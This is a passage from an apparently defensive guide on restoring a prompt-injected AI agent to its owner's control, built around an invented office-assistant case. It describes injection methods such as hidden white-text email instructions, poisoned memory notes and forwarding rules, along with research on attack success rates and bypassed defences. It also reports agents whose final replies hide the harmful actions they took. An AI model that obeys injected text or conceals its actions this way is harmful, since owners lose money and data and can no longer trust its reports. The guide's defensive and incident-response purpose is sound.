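# Restoring a prompt-injected or hijacked AI agent to its owner's control

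## What has to be recovered when an agent is hijacked

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a mail client or a payment service, with permissions its owner has given it. In a prompt injection, someone places text in an email, web page or other material the agent reads, and the agent follows that text as if it came from its owner. This can lead to a hijack, in which the agent pursues an outsider's instructions with its owner's permissions. To end the hijack and deal with its effects, the owner has to withdraw the agent's permissions, find out what it did, reverse what can still be reversed, clean its memory and decide when it may work again.

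Most research on prompt injection aims to prevent it. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, point out that this leaves a gap after a successful attack, when someone still has to find the step where the agent went wrong, list the changes it made and decide which can be undone. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and credentials between sessions, similarly finds that rollback (returning to a saved copy) gets the least attention of all the stages in the life of an agent's stored state.

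### How text takes over an agent

The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, provisionally describes an agent as a system that uses outside tools to pursue goals for a user. The parts of such a system that matter for recovery are the model, its tools, its permissions and its persistent state.

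The model takes in text and produces text. Some of its output is a request to use a tool, such as to list unread mail or transfer money to an account. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, repeating this until the task is complete.

A mail service or a bank accepts only authorized requests, so the harness attaches a credential that the owner granted when connecting the agent. The agent's tokens, keys and grants make up its delegated authority, which is its permission to act for the owner. An agent can sometimes pass part of that authority to another agent.

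Persistent state is everything that shapes the agent's behaviour across sessions: memory, instruction files, configuration, skills (packaged instructions for a kind of task), saved sessions and scheduled jobs. A hijack does not change the model's weights, which are fixed by training, so an attacker who wants to influence later sessions has to alter this state instead.

Injection works because the model receives the developer's instructions, the owner's request and the body of a stranger's email as a single stretch of text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) observes that applications have no reliable way to keep instructions apart from data. Suppose the owner asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The harness fetches ten messages, and one contains a paragraph in white type on a white background, addressed to any AI assistant and asking it to forward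 the mailbox to an outside address. The model may then output a call to create a forwarding rule. The harness attaches the owner's valid credential, so the mail service accepts the call without anyone having broken in, and the agent goes on to the summary.

A hijacked agent's summary of its work may look normal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition where, in most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final reply gave no hint of it. In one successful attack, an agent checking for urgent email marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its report to the user.

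### How common injection is, and how well prevention works

Injected text is already on the open web, though much of it is not criminal. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion URLs from a web archive, added finds from two internet-scanning services, and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages. The most common template asks the model to return random numbers. Thousands of other injections are meant to protect a site's content from AI systems or to expose automated visitors. When the researchers gave 13 models pages with injections to summarise, compliance was highest, at 8 per cent, among smaller models reading plain text. It fell to around 1 per cent or less when the page kept its structure. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) found in a similar sweep that the malicious share of such text grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. The level of skill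 was low, and the injections were mostly the work of individual site owners running experiments or pranks.

Those counts come from public pages, whose authors cannot choose who reads them, whereas someone who sends an email picks the recipient. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security firm Barracuda has found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. One was an invoice email with a concealed block meant to make the assistant add a false task changing a vendor's payment details. It is unclear how widely such emails circulate. According to a Sophos-sponsored article in SC Media, the best-known cases are still researchers' demonstrations, and no enterprise-scale catastrophe has happened so far.

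However, the access that would make such an email dangerous is common. A survey by the firm Menlo, cited in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, found that 36 per cent of consumers have given agents access to their email, 27 per cent to their calendars and 20 per cent to financial accounts. Manus, the agent in the headline, ran disguised code from an email and warned its owner only afterwards. A patch has since fixed the vulnerability.

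Defences have a poor record against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed most of 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks more than 90 per cent of the time, although the original papers had reported near-zero attack success for most of the 12. Two of the defences try to keep the model on the owner's task, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the owner's request after the untrusted material. Attacks from a fixed set succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against these two, but an automated search that revised its attacks based on earlier results succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.

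Newer models are much harder to hijack. In a competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, about 272,000 attempts on 13 models succeeded at rates between 0.5 and 8.5 per cent. The organisers regard these rates as an upper bound, because contestants could read the agent's conversation before writing the attack. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes benchmark success rates for Opus 5 of 0.2 per cent on a single attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the model as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software failed in all 129 test scenarios. In an evaluation without safeguards, Anthropic measured a success rate of 3.70 per cent for Opus 5 with extended thinking, against 31.5 per cent for its predecessor.

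Recovery is probably a shrinking problem for the owner of that model, but some attacks will still get through, at a rate that depends on the model and on how hard the attacker tries. Zero successes in 129 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3 per cent (the usual 95 per cent bound, which assumes a random sample of scenarios, and these were not one). At 0.2 per cent per attempt, someone who sends the same email to a thousand agents can expect two hijacks. Many owners also run other models. On the benchmark that Schneier quotes, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5 per cent of the time against Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. He thinks general prevention is impossible but that blocking in specific cases is getting much better. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, also rejects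 the idea that one can solve the problem and move on, and Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, still call injection the dominant unsolved security risk for agents.

### An invented case: the office assistant

A firm's owner might run an office assistant, an agent with access to mail, calendar, files and payments. The agent could be hijacked by reading an email that contains injected instructions.

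| When | What the agent does | What is left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | Reads an email with hidden instructions | The email, still in the mailbox |
| After that | Stores a note giving a supplier's "new" bank account | A false fact in the agent's memory |
| | Adds a mail-forwarding rule | Copies of incoming mail going to an outsider |
| | Shares a folder outside the firm | Files open to an outsider |
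| | Emails three clients | Three messages in other people's inboxes |
| | Pays 4,800 euros | Money in an outsider's account |
| | Creates a weekly job | A timer that will start the agent again |
| | Passes a task to a second agent | Another agent at work for the outsider |
| Tuesday, 10:00 | Pays a genuine invoice | A real debt, properly settled |
| Wednesday, 15:00 | Nothing new; the owner notices | All the agent's permissions, still valid |

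The owner notices on Wednesday at 15:00, 54 hours after the injection. The hijack window is longer than that, because it runs from the first malicious influence on the agent until the agent loses its authority, and at that point the agent can still send mail and transfer money. Some of the damage has also not happened yet, since a weekly job created on Monday may not have run by Wednesday.

Tuesday's invoice is legitimate but falls inside the window, so an owner who reverses everything since Monday at 09:00 will leave a supplier unpaid. El Hamraoui and colleagues allow for this in their definitions, where an agent that has gone off course may return to legitimate work for a while and then stray again. To keep their recovery method simple, however, they assume that every step after the onset is off-task, which would misclassify the invoice.

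### Why a password change fixes little

Account recovery, the procedure for regaining a lost mail or bank login, starts from a dispute. Someone else holds the login, and the provider has to work out which of two claimants owns the account. It checks recovery addresses, phone numbers and familiar devices. Some providers also make the claimant wait, so that the other party has time to object. The provider then gives the owner a new password and ends the intruder's sessions. The owner may still have damage to repair, since human intruders also add forwarding rules and move money, but the provider has settled who owns the account.

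In the office case, the owner never lost the login, and nobody else claims the agent. The agent had permission for every action it took, including sending the payment order to the bank. The fault lies in what the agent read on Monday and what it then stored.

Suppose the owner changes the mail password at five past three on Wednesday. Depending on the service, the agent's existing tokens may keep working. Even if they all stop, the forwarding rule stays in place because it is a mailbox setting, and the outsider can still open the shared folder. Changing the password also doesn't recover the 4,800 euros or stop the second agent, which has its own permissions and carries on with its task. When the owner reconnects the office assistant under the new password, the agent loads its note about the supplier and pays that supplier's next real invoice into the attacker's account, using a new, valid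 credential.

*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli et al., 2026), an incident response guide published by the Cloud Security Alliance, notes that security teams have rehearsed plans for account takeover. Those plans contain an incident by isolating a machine or disabling an account. But an attack on an AI system can happen without malware, a compromised credential or a network intrusion, so it may never set off the alarms that would start the plan. The guide proposes that investigators ask what the hijacked session could reach as well as what the attacker did there. For the office assistant, that means every mailbox folder, every file and the firm's money.

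### The four things to restore

Going through the parts of an agent shows what has to be recovered. A hijacker misuses the agent's permissions, acts on the world through its tools, and can write to its persistent state. The model itself is unchanged, which creates a separate difficulty.

Authority is the most urgent thing to recover, because everything else can keep getting worse while the agent is able to act. It is restored when only the owner, and those the owner has chosen, can act in the owner's name. Switching off the office assistant is not enough, because on Monday it passed a task to a second agent, which may still be able to act. The owner needs to know which credential permitted which action, but *Always-On Agents* notes that the research it surveys mostly treats credentials as configuration and includes almost no work on tracing this.

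Recovery also has to address the agent's effects in the world, which outlast both the session and the agent. Winding the conversation back to a point before the bad email does not undo them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that removing turns from the model's prompt does not restore changed files or recall sent requests. El Hamraoui and colleagues call a change irreversible if, at the time of recovery, the agent has no available operation that restores the earlier state from the information it then has. By that definition, the emails to the three clients are irreversible once they arrive. A folder share is normally reversible, but ending it does not remove copies the outsider has already taken.

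Persistent state needs its own repair because the attacker can use it to regain control of the agent. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can carry a false premise forward indefinitely, even after its source is gone. A poisoned memory entry is a stored item that brings an attacker's instruction or false fact into later sessions. SC Media's article compares it to a backdoor that loads each time the agent starts. The office case has at least two such items, the supplier note and the weekly job, and deleting Monday's email leaves both in place.

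Finally, the owner needs grounds for trust, meaning evidence on which to decide whether to use the agent again. The owner lost these grounds by learning that this model, with these permissions, follows this sort of text, not through anything the attacker altered. Even a perfect clean-up leaves the model with the same weakness. One clean run with Monday's email proves very little because, as Meghnagi and colleagues note, the same malicious prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next. Asking the agent what it did is also unreliable, since many of the attacks in the competition left its final reply looking innocent. The evidence has to come from outside the agent, from the records of the bank and the mail service and from any logs that the harness keeps where the agent cannot write.

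### Four cases, and what each one needs

Not every hijack damages all four, and some incidents that look like hijacks to the owner are not. It helps to sort incidents by the repair they need.

The mildest case is single-session injection, in which the agent follows hostile text but nothing malicious enters its persistent state before the session ends. The owner has to deal with whatever the agent did during the session but can leave its memory alone. The agent can still do harm in that time, such as making a payment. El Hamraoui and colleagues separate one-off errors from those whose cause persists, such as a poisoned document still in the mailbox. In the second case, running the agent again in a fresh session exposes it to the same trigger, so someone has to remove or quarantine the email.

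In a persistent injection, the hostile text has led the agent to write something that later sessions will load or run. The owner must also search memory, instruction files, configuration and scheduled jobs, and every session since the first bad entry is suspect because it may have acted on that entry. *Always-On Agents* describes how the threat extends from a single session to the whole system once persistent state carries the attacker's text forward.

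Recovery is different when an attacker copies a token or session cookie and uses it from another machine. The agent may not be compromised, and its logs won't show the attacker's activity because the agent took no part in it. Google describes malware that steals session cookies from a browser, which lets an attacker open the accounts without the password. The owner has to cancel the stolen credential and check the records of each service it opened. Searching the agent's memory won't help unless the theft began with an injection.

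In a command-channel takeover, the attacker controls the chat account, mailbox or phone that the owner uses to give the agent orders. No injection is necessary, and the agent is working as designed. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes a staged example in which attackers who already control a chief executive's account use its AI assistant, Microsoft Copilot. In the scenario, the finance team changes bank details and sends 247,500 dollars to the attackers, while a forwarding rule hides the team's replies from the executive. This is the one case where the old problem of account recovery has to be solved in full, since somebody must establish who the owner is before anyone's instructions to the agent count. Until then, cleaning the agent or cancelling its tokens has little lasting effect, because whoever controls the channel can grant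 new tokens.

El Hamraoui and colleagues' classification excludes stolen credentials and command-channel takeovers because it covers only steps the agent took that departed from its task. An owner who starts from the agent's logs will miss them too.

Judging by the note and the weekly job, the office assistant's hijack began as a persistent injection, but it may since have become a different kind of hijack. Since Monday the forwarding rule has been copying the firm's incoming mail, including login codes and password-reset links, to an outsider. Over those 54 hours, the outsider could have used them to take over other accounts, perhaps including the one the owner uses to command the agent. At 15:00 on Wednesday the owner can't tell whether this has happened, and has to treat the credentials and the command channel as suspect until the records show otherwise.

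## Withdrawing the agent's tokens, keys and delegated tasks

Between 15:00 and 16:00 on Wednesday, the owner has to stop the office assistant, save its logs and working memory, and revoke its credentials so that they stop working before their scheduled expiry.

### The first hour

The owner should stop the agent first, because this is quick and a running agent can make another payment while the owner looks for the right settings page. The owner should stop it from outside, by suspending the harness, because typing "stop" into the chat relies on a model that has been following someone else's instructions. The owner also has to switch off whatever starts the agent, such as a weekly job or a rule that runs it when new mail arrives.

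Suspending the program is better than killing it, because the agent's working memory may exist only in the running program. That memory consists of the text in the model's context, the results of its tool calls and any calls still pending. The owner, or whoever runs the platform, should copy it to a place where the agent cannot write, along with the harness's logs, the agent's stored notes and the list of connected services. The list should be copied before any app is removed, since a settings page may stop showing an app's permissions after that.

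The owner can then revoke the credentials. Leaving this until last is risky, because suspending the agent does not stop an outsider who has copied one of its tokens. If there is any sign of this, such as activity from an unfamiliar address, the owner should revoke the credentials at once and accept a less complete record. Otherwise, saving the record should take minutes rather than hours, and if two people are available, one can do this while the other revokes the credentials.

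In the office case, the owner has to switch off the forwarding rule before revoking any credentials. Mail providers often send a message to the mailbox when someone removes an app or resets a password, and the rule would forward that message to the outsider. The owner should note where the rule sends mail before switching it off, and should work from a device and an account that the agent never used.

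### What the agent holds

The assistant's connections probably use OAuth, a standard that lets a program use an account at another service without knowing its password. When the owner connected the mailbox, the provider's authorization server recorded a grant and issued two tokens to the harness. The access token opens the mailbox for a short time, often about an hour. The refresh token lasts much longer, and the harness uses it to get new access tokens.

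Agents need refresh tokens because their work can outlast an access token, as South (2025) points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards. But an outsider who has copied the refresh token can also keep using it to get new access tokens until someone revokes it.

Some services use a static API key instead, a fixed string that works until someone deletes or replaces it. Criminals collect these keys in bulk. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* summarises Amazon's account of a campaign that began on 3 October 2026 and lasted about a month. The attackers' AI agents searched exposed AI applications for keys, tested them and added the working ones to a shared pool, which paid for more searching. In one campaign, the operators had their agents grade each credential by whether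 it worked and what it gave access to. Amazon stresses that the attackers did not necessarily breach every target in the records. Still, an owner who finds that a key has leaked can't assume that attackers haven't noticed it.

An agent that runs on a cloud platform usually has temporary cloud credentials as well. The platform issues them for a role, which is a named set of permissions. They expire within hours, but the platform keeps supplying new ones for as long as the agent has the role. An administrator generally can't cancel a single set, so the usual remedy is to change the role, for instance to block all credentials issued before a certain time.

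| Credential | How long it normally works | How to end it early |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | Minutes to hours | Revoke it, if the service checks for revocation |
| Refresh token | Days, months or indefinitely | Revoke it at the authorization server |
| Static API key | Until someone deletes it | Delete or replace it |
| Temporary cloud credentials | Usually hours | Change the role's permissions |
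| Browser session cookie | Hours to weeks | Sign out of all sessions |

The last row applies to agents that operate a web browser as a person would. South notes that such agents bypass the authorization controls built for programs. They use an ordinary login session, so the owner will not find them in the list of connected apps.

When an agent uses the owner's own login, the owner has no separate credential to revoke and has to sign out everywhere to cut off the agent. South writes that services often cannot tell an agent from the user. He recommends true delegation instead, in which the agent proves that it is acting on someone's behalf and remains identifiable as the agent.

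### What OAuth revocation guarantees

Under RFC 7009, the 2013 internet standard for OAuth revocation, the program that holds a token sends it to the authorization server with a request to cancel it. The server checks that it issued the token to that program, invalidates the token and returns a success code. An owner normally gets the same result by removing the agent from the account's list of connected apps.

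The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends it for access tokens. When someone revokes a refresh token, the server should also cancel the access tokens from the same grant if it can. A server that revokes an access token doesn't have to cancel the refresh token, so if the owner revokes only the access token, the harness may still be able to use the refresh token to get a new one within seconds. It is safer to revoke the refresh token, or the whole grant where the provider offers that.

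A success code does not prove that the intended token has been revoked. A server returns the same code for a token it does not recognise, on the reasoning that an unknown token is already unusable, so someone who submits the wrong string will still see a success. The standard also allows for a delay during which the revocation has reached some of a provider's servers but not others.

Revoking the agent's token also may not revoke tokens held by the servers it connects through. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which the agent logs in to an intermediate server and that server logs in to the final service. South reports that the protocol has not fully standardised the second login, which often relies on custom code. If the owner revokes only the agent's token for the intermediate server, that server's own token for the customer database may still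 work, so the owner should revoke both.

### How long a revoked token keeps working

Many access tokens contain an expiry time and a digital signature from the authorization server. A service that validates tokens offline checks only these two things. This is fast and works even when the authorization server is down, but the service accepts a revoked token until it expires. Other services query the authorization server to check whether a token is still valid, or keep a list of revoked tokens that the server updates.

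The residual window is the time for which a token still works after its revocation. Write *L* for the token's lifetime, *t* for the time from issue to revocation and *d* for the delay before the service receives notice. Then:

- a service that validates offline accepts the token for a further *L* − *t*;
- a service that checks for revocation accepts it for a further *d* or *L* − *t*, whichever is shorter.

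Suppose the harness obtained a 60-minute mail token at 15:00, just before the owner suspended it, and the owner revokes the grant at 15:10. If the mail service validates tokens offline, a copy of the token will open the mailbox until 16:00, 50 minutes after the revocation. If the service checks for revocation and the revocation notice takes two minutes to arrive, the copy will stop working at 15:12. If the owner had instead revoked the grant at 15:59, the copy would have stopped working at 16:00 in both cases, because the token would have expired before the notice arrived.

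The suspended assistant can't use the token during those 50 minutes, but an outsider with a copy could, and so could the second agent if the assistant passed it on. The hijack window ends only when the agent's authority does, so anyone reviewing the mailbox records should read through to 16:00 rather than stopping at 15:10.

The simplest way to narrow the gap between revoking a token and its ceasing to work is to shorten its lifetime. A five-minute token can work for at most five minutes after it is revoked, but the harness must renew it twelve times an hour instead of once and will stop working soon after the authorization server does. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) discusses credentials that lapse unless a controlling program keeps renewing them. None of this helps if the refresh token still works, because whoever holds it can get a new access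 token whenever the old one expires.

### Warnings between providers

For a service that checks for revocation, the delay depends on how the service is notified. The office assistant's mail, file storage and bank may belong to three different companies, and the bank would not normally know that the mail provider has just cancelled a grant.

Under the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation standard, a provider that ends a session or discovers a leaked credential sends a signed message, called a security event token, to the other providers that have subscribed to its warnings. Subscribers can receive these messages as events occur or collect them at intervals, which adds delay.

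A warning can shorten the residual window from 50 minutes to a few, but only if the companies have already set up a subscription. The framework also lets the recipient decide how to respond. A bank might end every session at once, ask for a new login before the next payment, or do nothing. These messages generally concern a user or a session, so when an agent shares its owner's login, the bank can only sign out both or neither. A warning that arrives after the bank has accepted a payment order cannot stop that payment by itself.

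### Limiting the number of uses

An owner can also limit the damage, without relying on anyone to receive a notice, by issuing a token that works only a fixed number of times. A token good for 20 messages stops working after the twentieth, even if nobody has noticed the hijack.

Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* describes an incident, investigated by Cloudflare, in which attackers obtained a token that had no rate limit and worked from any address. Investigators counted about 400 requests to copy out databases within one hour, though Cloudflare did not confirm that any succeeded. At that pace, an outsider could make about 330 requests in a residual window of 50 minutes. A cap of 20 uses would limit the outsider to 20 requests, however long the window lasted.

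The cap works only if the count is kept in one place. If five servers each keep their own, a limit of 20 becomes a limit of 100. A shared counter solves this, but then every use needs an online check, which is what offline validation was meant to avoid. The counter must also never go back to an older saved copy, since that would make used approvals valid again.

The number of uses is also a poor measure of harm for some tools. The attacker in the office case needed only one payment to take 4,800 euros, so a payment token needs a limit on the amount and preferably on the payees. One request to a mail service may return hundreds of messages. Use limits suit actions that are rare in the agent's normal work and harmful when they go wrong, such as payments and folder shares. An assistant reads mail all day, so a cap on reading low enough to protect the owner would probably stop the agent from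 doing its job.

### Authority that outlives the token

Even if every token stopped working at 15:10, the assistant could have left behind things that keep working without it. Zhu and Wang call these "carriers", meaning anything that can preserve, pass on or use authority, including tasks, credentials, queue entries, timers and reservations.

In OAuth token exchange, a program presents one token and receives another, such as a narrower one for a second agent. The standard, RFC 8693, does not closely link the two. Revoking the original therefore leaves the derived token working until it expires, unless the authorization server has kept its own record that one came from the other.

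The second agent in the office case may have such a token on top of its own permissions, and may have passed part of the task to a third agent. South warns that these chains have no clear mechanism for narrowing permissions at each step, so an agent three steps away might hold as much authority as the assistant did. The owner has to follow the chain to its end, and a different company may hold the record of each link.

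Some delegated tasks don't use the agent's token when they run. Once a service has accepted a message into a queue, a worker program may process it later without checking who sent it or whether that sender still has permission. A scheduled job starts at its set time, perhaps with its own credential. If the agent had scheduled a bank transfer for Friday, the bank might execute it without checking the token again, since it had already done so when it accepted the order.

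Zhu and Wang construct a case in which the usual signs of a successful shutdown are all misleading. A task creates a queue message and a reservation at another company. The controller cancels the task, receives confirmation, revokes the token and sees the local program exit. But the queue had accepted the message before the cancellation, and a remote worker can still use it to turn the reservation into a real purchase or transfer.

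The confirmation in this example is genuine. MCP and Agent2Agent, a protocol through which agents pass tasks to one another, both treat cancellation as a request that the other side tries to carry out. This is sensible because remote work may already be past the point where it can stop, but the owner should not take "cancelled" to mean that nothing more will happen. Zhu and Wang cite earlier tests of the stop controls in agent frameworks, in which some work continued after a cancellation or timeout and some actions ran again.

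How much the owner has to clean up depends on how far a task has progressed. If an agent has only proposed the task, the owner can usually discard it. Once another service has accepted it, the owner may need to remove a queue entry, and once it is running, the owner may also need to find new credentials. A task that is nearly done may finish before the cancellation takes effect.

### Proving that nothing can still act

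The owner wants to establish what Zhu and Wang call root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original grant from which the agent's other permissions derive. It is quiescent when nothing that depends on it can cause a new effect at any of the listed services, and the records account for every effect those services accepted during the shutdown. Work that depends on a different grant may continue. The procedure has four steps.

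A central ledger keeps a version number for each grant of authority. To begin the shutdown, a coordinating program retires the current version, say version 7, and moves the ledger to version 8. In the same transaction, it freezes the list of services reachable by work done under version 7 and the list of messages already sent under it. After that, nobody can issue, extend or pass on authority under version 7. Existing tokens can still be used and existing tasks can still run, however, because the services have not yet received the update.

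**Each service needs a barrier.** Every service that can still produce an effect must refuse requests that depend on version 7. The barrier belongs at the last point where the service decides whether to go ahead. At a bank, this is the final authorization check before a payment proceeds. A barrier where the bank first receives orders would miss Friday's transfer, because the bank has already received that order.

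Some requests will get through after the grant is retired but before a service installs its barrier. The procedure allows this, but the service has to produce a signed receipt for each one, showing that it accepted the request before installing the barrier. Each service determines the order from its own log, because entry 500 at the bank could have been written before or after entry 500 at the mail provider.

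Checking each provider separately can miss a message in transit between them. The mail provider might report that it has nothing waiting to go out just before it sends a message, and the storage provider might report that nothing has come in just before that message arrives. Both reports are true, but the message can still have an effect. To catch such messages, every handoff carries a unique number. The sender records the number once, and the receiver records exactly one outcome for it: the message was accepted, refused at the barrier or allowed to expire under an enforced deadline. The numbers sent and received must match exactly. Any accepted message then counts as work to close at the receiver's end.

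A separate verifier examines the evidence from all the services and gives one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means that the evidence is complete and shows that nothing can still act. "Not quiescent" means that the verifier has found something that can still act, such as an open task. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing or contradictory. Waiting longer, a majority of favourable reports or the agent's own claim is never enough to change "not quiescent" or "indeterminate" to "quiescent".

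The office case at 16:00 might look like this:

| Where authority could remain | What the owner has found | Verdict for this part |
|---|---|---|
| Mail service | Grant revoked, last token expired, no unsent messages | Quiescent |
| Bank | Grant revoked, one transfer still waiting for Friday | Not quiescent |
| Scheduler | Weekly job switched off, no copies elsewhere | Quiescent |
| Second agent | The company that runs it has not replied | Indeterminate |

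The overall verdict is "not quiescent" until the bank cancels the transfer (which this table adds to the original case). It is then "indeterminate" until the second agent's operator replies, even if that takes a week. An owner who assumed that no reply meant no problem would have considered the work finished at 16:00.

A verdict of "quiescent" would be useful, but it covers only future effects. Monday's 4,800 euros would still be in the attacker's account, and the outsider would still know what was in the forwarded mail.

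#### What the tests found

Zhu and Wang tested the procedure on 17 cases for which they had registered the expected outcomes, and all 17 matched. The most useful comparison involves an effect that the agent had scheduled before the shutdown. The effect still went through in two runs where the controller only cancelled the task, and in a third where the controller retired the grant but installed no barrier. It failed in the two runs that combined retirement with a barrier, in a run that included a restart and in one where an outdated process tried to act.

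A separately written checker confirmed the records of all 17 cases. The researchers also altered records in 44 ways that broke the rules while keeping the cryptographic hashes consistent, and the checker rejected all 44.

These results support the claim that retiring a grant isn't enough without barriers, but they are weaker evidence that the method would work in an ordinary office. The tests used a simulated service in place of the bank and involved no outside services. The program matched 17 expected outcomes, which shows that it follows its design. That design assumes that the list of services is complete, that every permission has a known origin and that each service can install a barrier and report honestly on it. Zhu and Wang accept that a service can't contribute to a positive verdict if it offers no way to query it, block it or obtain a final receipt.

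An owner relying on ordinary settings pages would probably get "indeterminate" for most services. That result is still useful because the owner then knows which companies to call and has a reason to keep watching the bank account after all the visible tokens are gone.

### When another grant supports the same work

The delegation tree includes the assistant, every agent it passed work to and everything those agents started. Cutting off the whole tree is quick and may be the right thing to do in the first minutes, but it can also cut off agents that are working for someone else as well.

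Suppose the second agent prepares the firm's tax filings under a separate grant from the accountant, and on Monday it also took on the hijacked assistant's task. Deleting the agent would stop both the hijacker's task and the tax filings. Leaving it alone would be worse, since it could keep using the assistant's authority while appearing to act under the accountant's. VERA, earlier work on revocation that Zhu and Wang cite, explicitly aims to preserve any permission that has another valid path when one link in a delegation chain is removed.

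Zhu and Wang handle this by recording which sets of grants are sufficient for each task. Suppose the owner's grant is *A* and the accountant's is *B*. If either is enough to read the firm's ledger, the record is {*A*}, {*B*}. If a tax payment needs both, the record is {*A*, *B*}. After the owner's grant is withdrawn, reading the ledger can continue under *B*, but the tax payment cannot go ahead. A system that only listed both grants beside each task would have to treat the two tasks the same way, either stopping the legitimate reading or allowing the payment without the owner's approval.

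The record also shows which set the agent was relying on. If the second agent was reading the ledger under *A*, it can continue only if the service makes a new authorization decision under *B* for exactly the same operation and switches the work over in one step. Agents further down the chain do not inherit the switch, so each one needs its own decision or must be explicitly covered by the same step.

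This avoids interrupting the accountant's work unnecessarily, but an agent with a valid grant may still be behaving badly. The second agent read a task written under a hijacker's influence and may have stored part of it in memory. If delaying the tax filing by a day would do little harm, it makes sense to suspend the second agent anyway and leave the accountant's grant in place. If the filing is due that afternoon, somebody could do it by hand.

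### Agents the attacker never addressed

So far, the owner has been able to find the other agents by tracing delegated tasks outward from the assistant. But a hijacker with a broad enough credential can reach agents that have never received a task from the assistant.

In October 2026 the security firm Zenity Labs described a chain of weaknesses, which it named AgentCorruption, in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which companies run agents in Amazon's cloud, AWS. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that someone who could chat with one publicly available agent could obtain its temporary cloud credentials, which gave access to all the AgentCore agents in the same account and region. The researchers could download the agents' source code, read their private conversations with users, change their memory and call agents that the customer had meant to keep internal. They could also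 fetch API keys and OAuth secrets for the outside services the agents used.

The damage spread because the default role covered every AgentCore resource in the region, not just the one agent. Cornelißen writes that a narrower role would have limited the harm to the agent the attacker was talking to.

Revoking only the public agent's credentials would achieve very little in this case, since they expire within hours anyway. The API keys the attacker obtained with them may work for years, and instructions planted in another agent's memory also outlast the credentials. So the owner has to deal with everything the role could reach, whether or not the attacker interacted with it. That means narrowing the role, replacing every key and secret it could read, and suspending the agents whose memory it could change until someone has examined them.

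AWS disputes that this was a vulnerability. According to Cornelißen, a spokesperson said the research showed "expected and documented behavior", and in April AWS had closed Zenity's first report as merely informative. But AWS did change the service. New agents have had better protection for their credentials since February 2026, and Zenity found the default role unchanged on 22 June but much narrower on 29 September. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* also dates the end of the excessive permissions to September. A customer dealing with a hijack from the spring would have to plan for the old role, because an attacker could have used its permissions whether or not they were documented.

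Zenity's findings came from a demonstration by researchers, and others have also pointed to AgentCore's permissions. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the role that AgentCore's starter toolkit creates automatically and found that it also exposed one agent's stored conversations to another. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* covers two flaws, since corrected, that BeyondTrust found in AgentCore's software kit. Under certain conditions, the flaws let an attacker obtain temporary credentials, and the consequences again depended on how much the role allowed.

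BeyondTrust also noted that an attacker's activity could look like the application's normal activity in AWS's logs. The owner should therefore replace every secret that was within reach, even if the logs show no signs of misuse.

Giving each agent its own identity would shorten the list. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026) reports that AWS announced IAM for Agents, which gives each agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity and its own credentials, at its conference at the end of 2026. An owner could then cancel one agent's access without signing out the others, and see more easily which agent had done what. But an agent with its own identity can still have far too many permissions. Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026) reports AWS CEO Matt Garman's view that an agent working for an employee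 should have at most that employee's permissions, and often fewer.

A tool from one cloud provider also can't do the whole job for a firm whose agents use several. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that large companies will need to govern agents across different clouds and applications as one environment, and that she doesn't think the industry has fully solved this. The office owner has the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because the mail provider, the storage provider, the bank and the second agent's operator each have their own settings page or telephone number. On Wednesday afternoon the owner has to go through them one at a time.

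## Establishing what the agent did while hijacked

By 16:00 on Wednesday the owner has stopped the office assistant, copied its logs and revoked the credentials within reach. The owner next needs to list what the assistant did during the hijack window, separating the attacker's actions from the firm's ordinary work. Without this list, the owner can't tell which payments to dispute or which stored notes to distrust.

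### Finding when the hijack began

An investigation usually starts from the damage and works backwards. Suppose the owner noticed the 4,800-euro payment on a bank statement. The harness's log shows that the assistant took the payee's account number from a note in its memory. The memory log shows that the assistant wrote the note in a Monday morning session, just after reading an email that contained the same number. The hijack window therefore starts at 09:00, when the email reached the model.

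The window starts before the first unauthorized action because hostile text must reach the model before it can influence what the agent does. The gap may be only seconds, but it can be much longer if the agent stores the text. If the supplier's next invoice had been due three weeks after the hijack began, the first diverted payment might not have happened until then.

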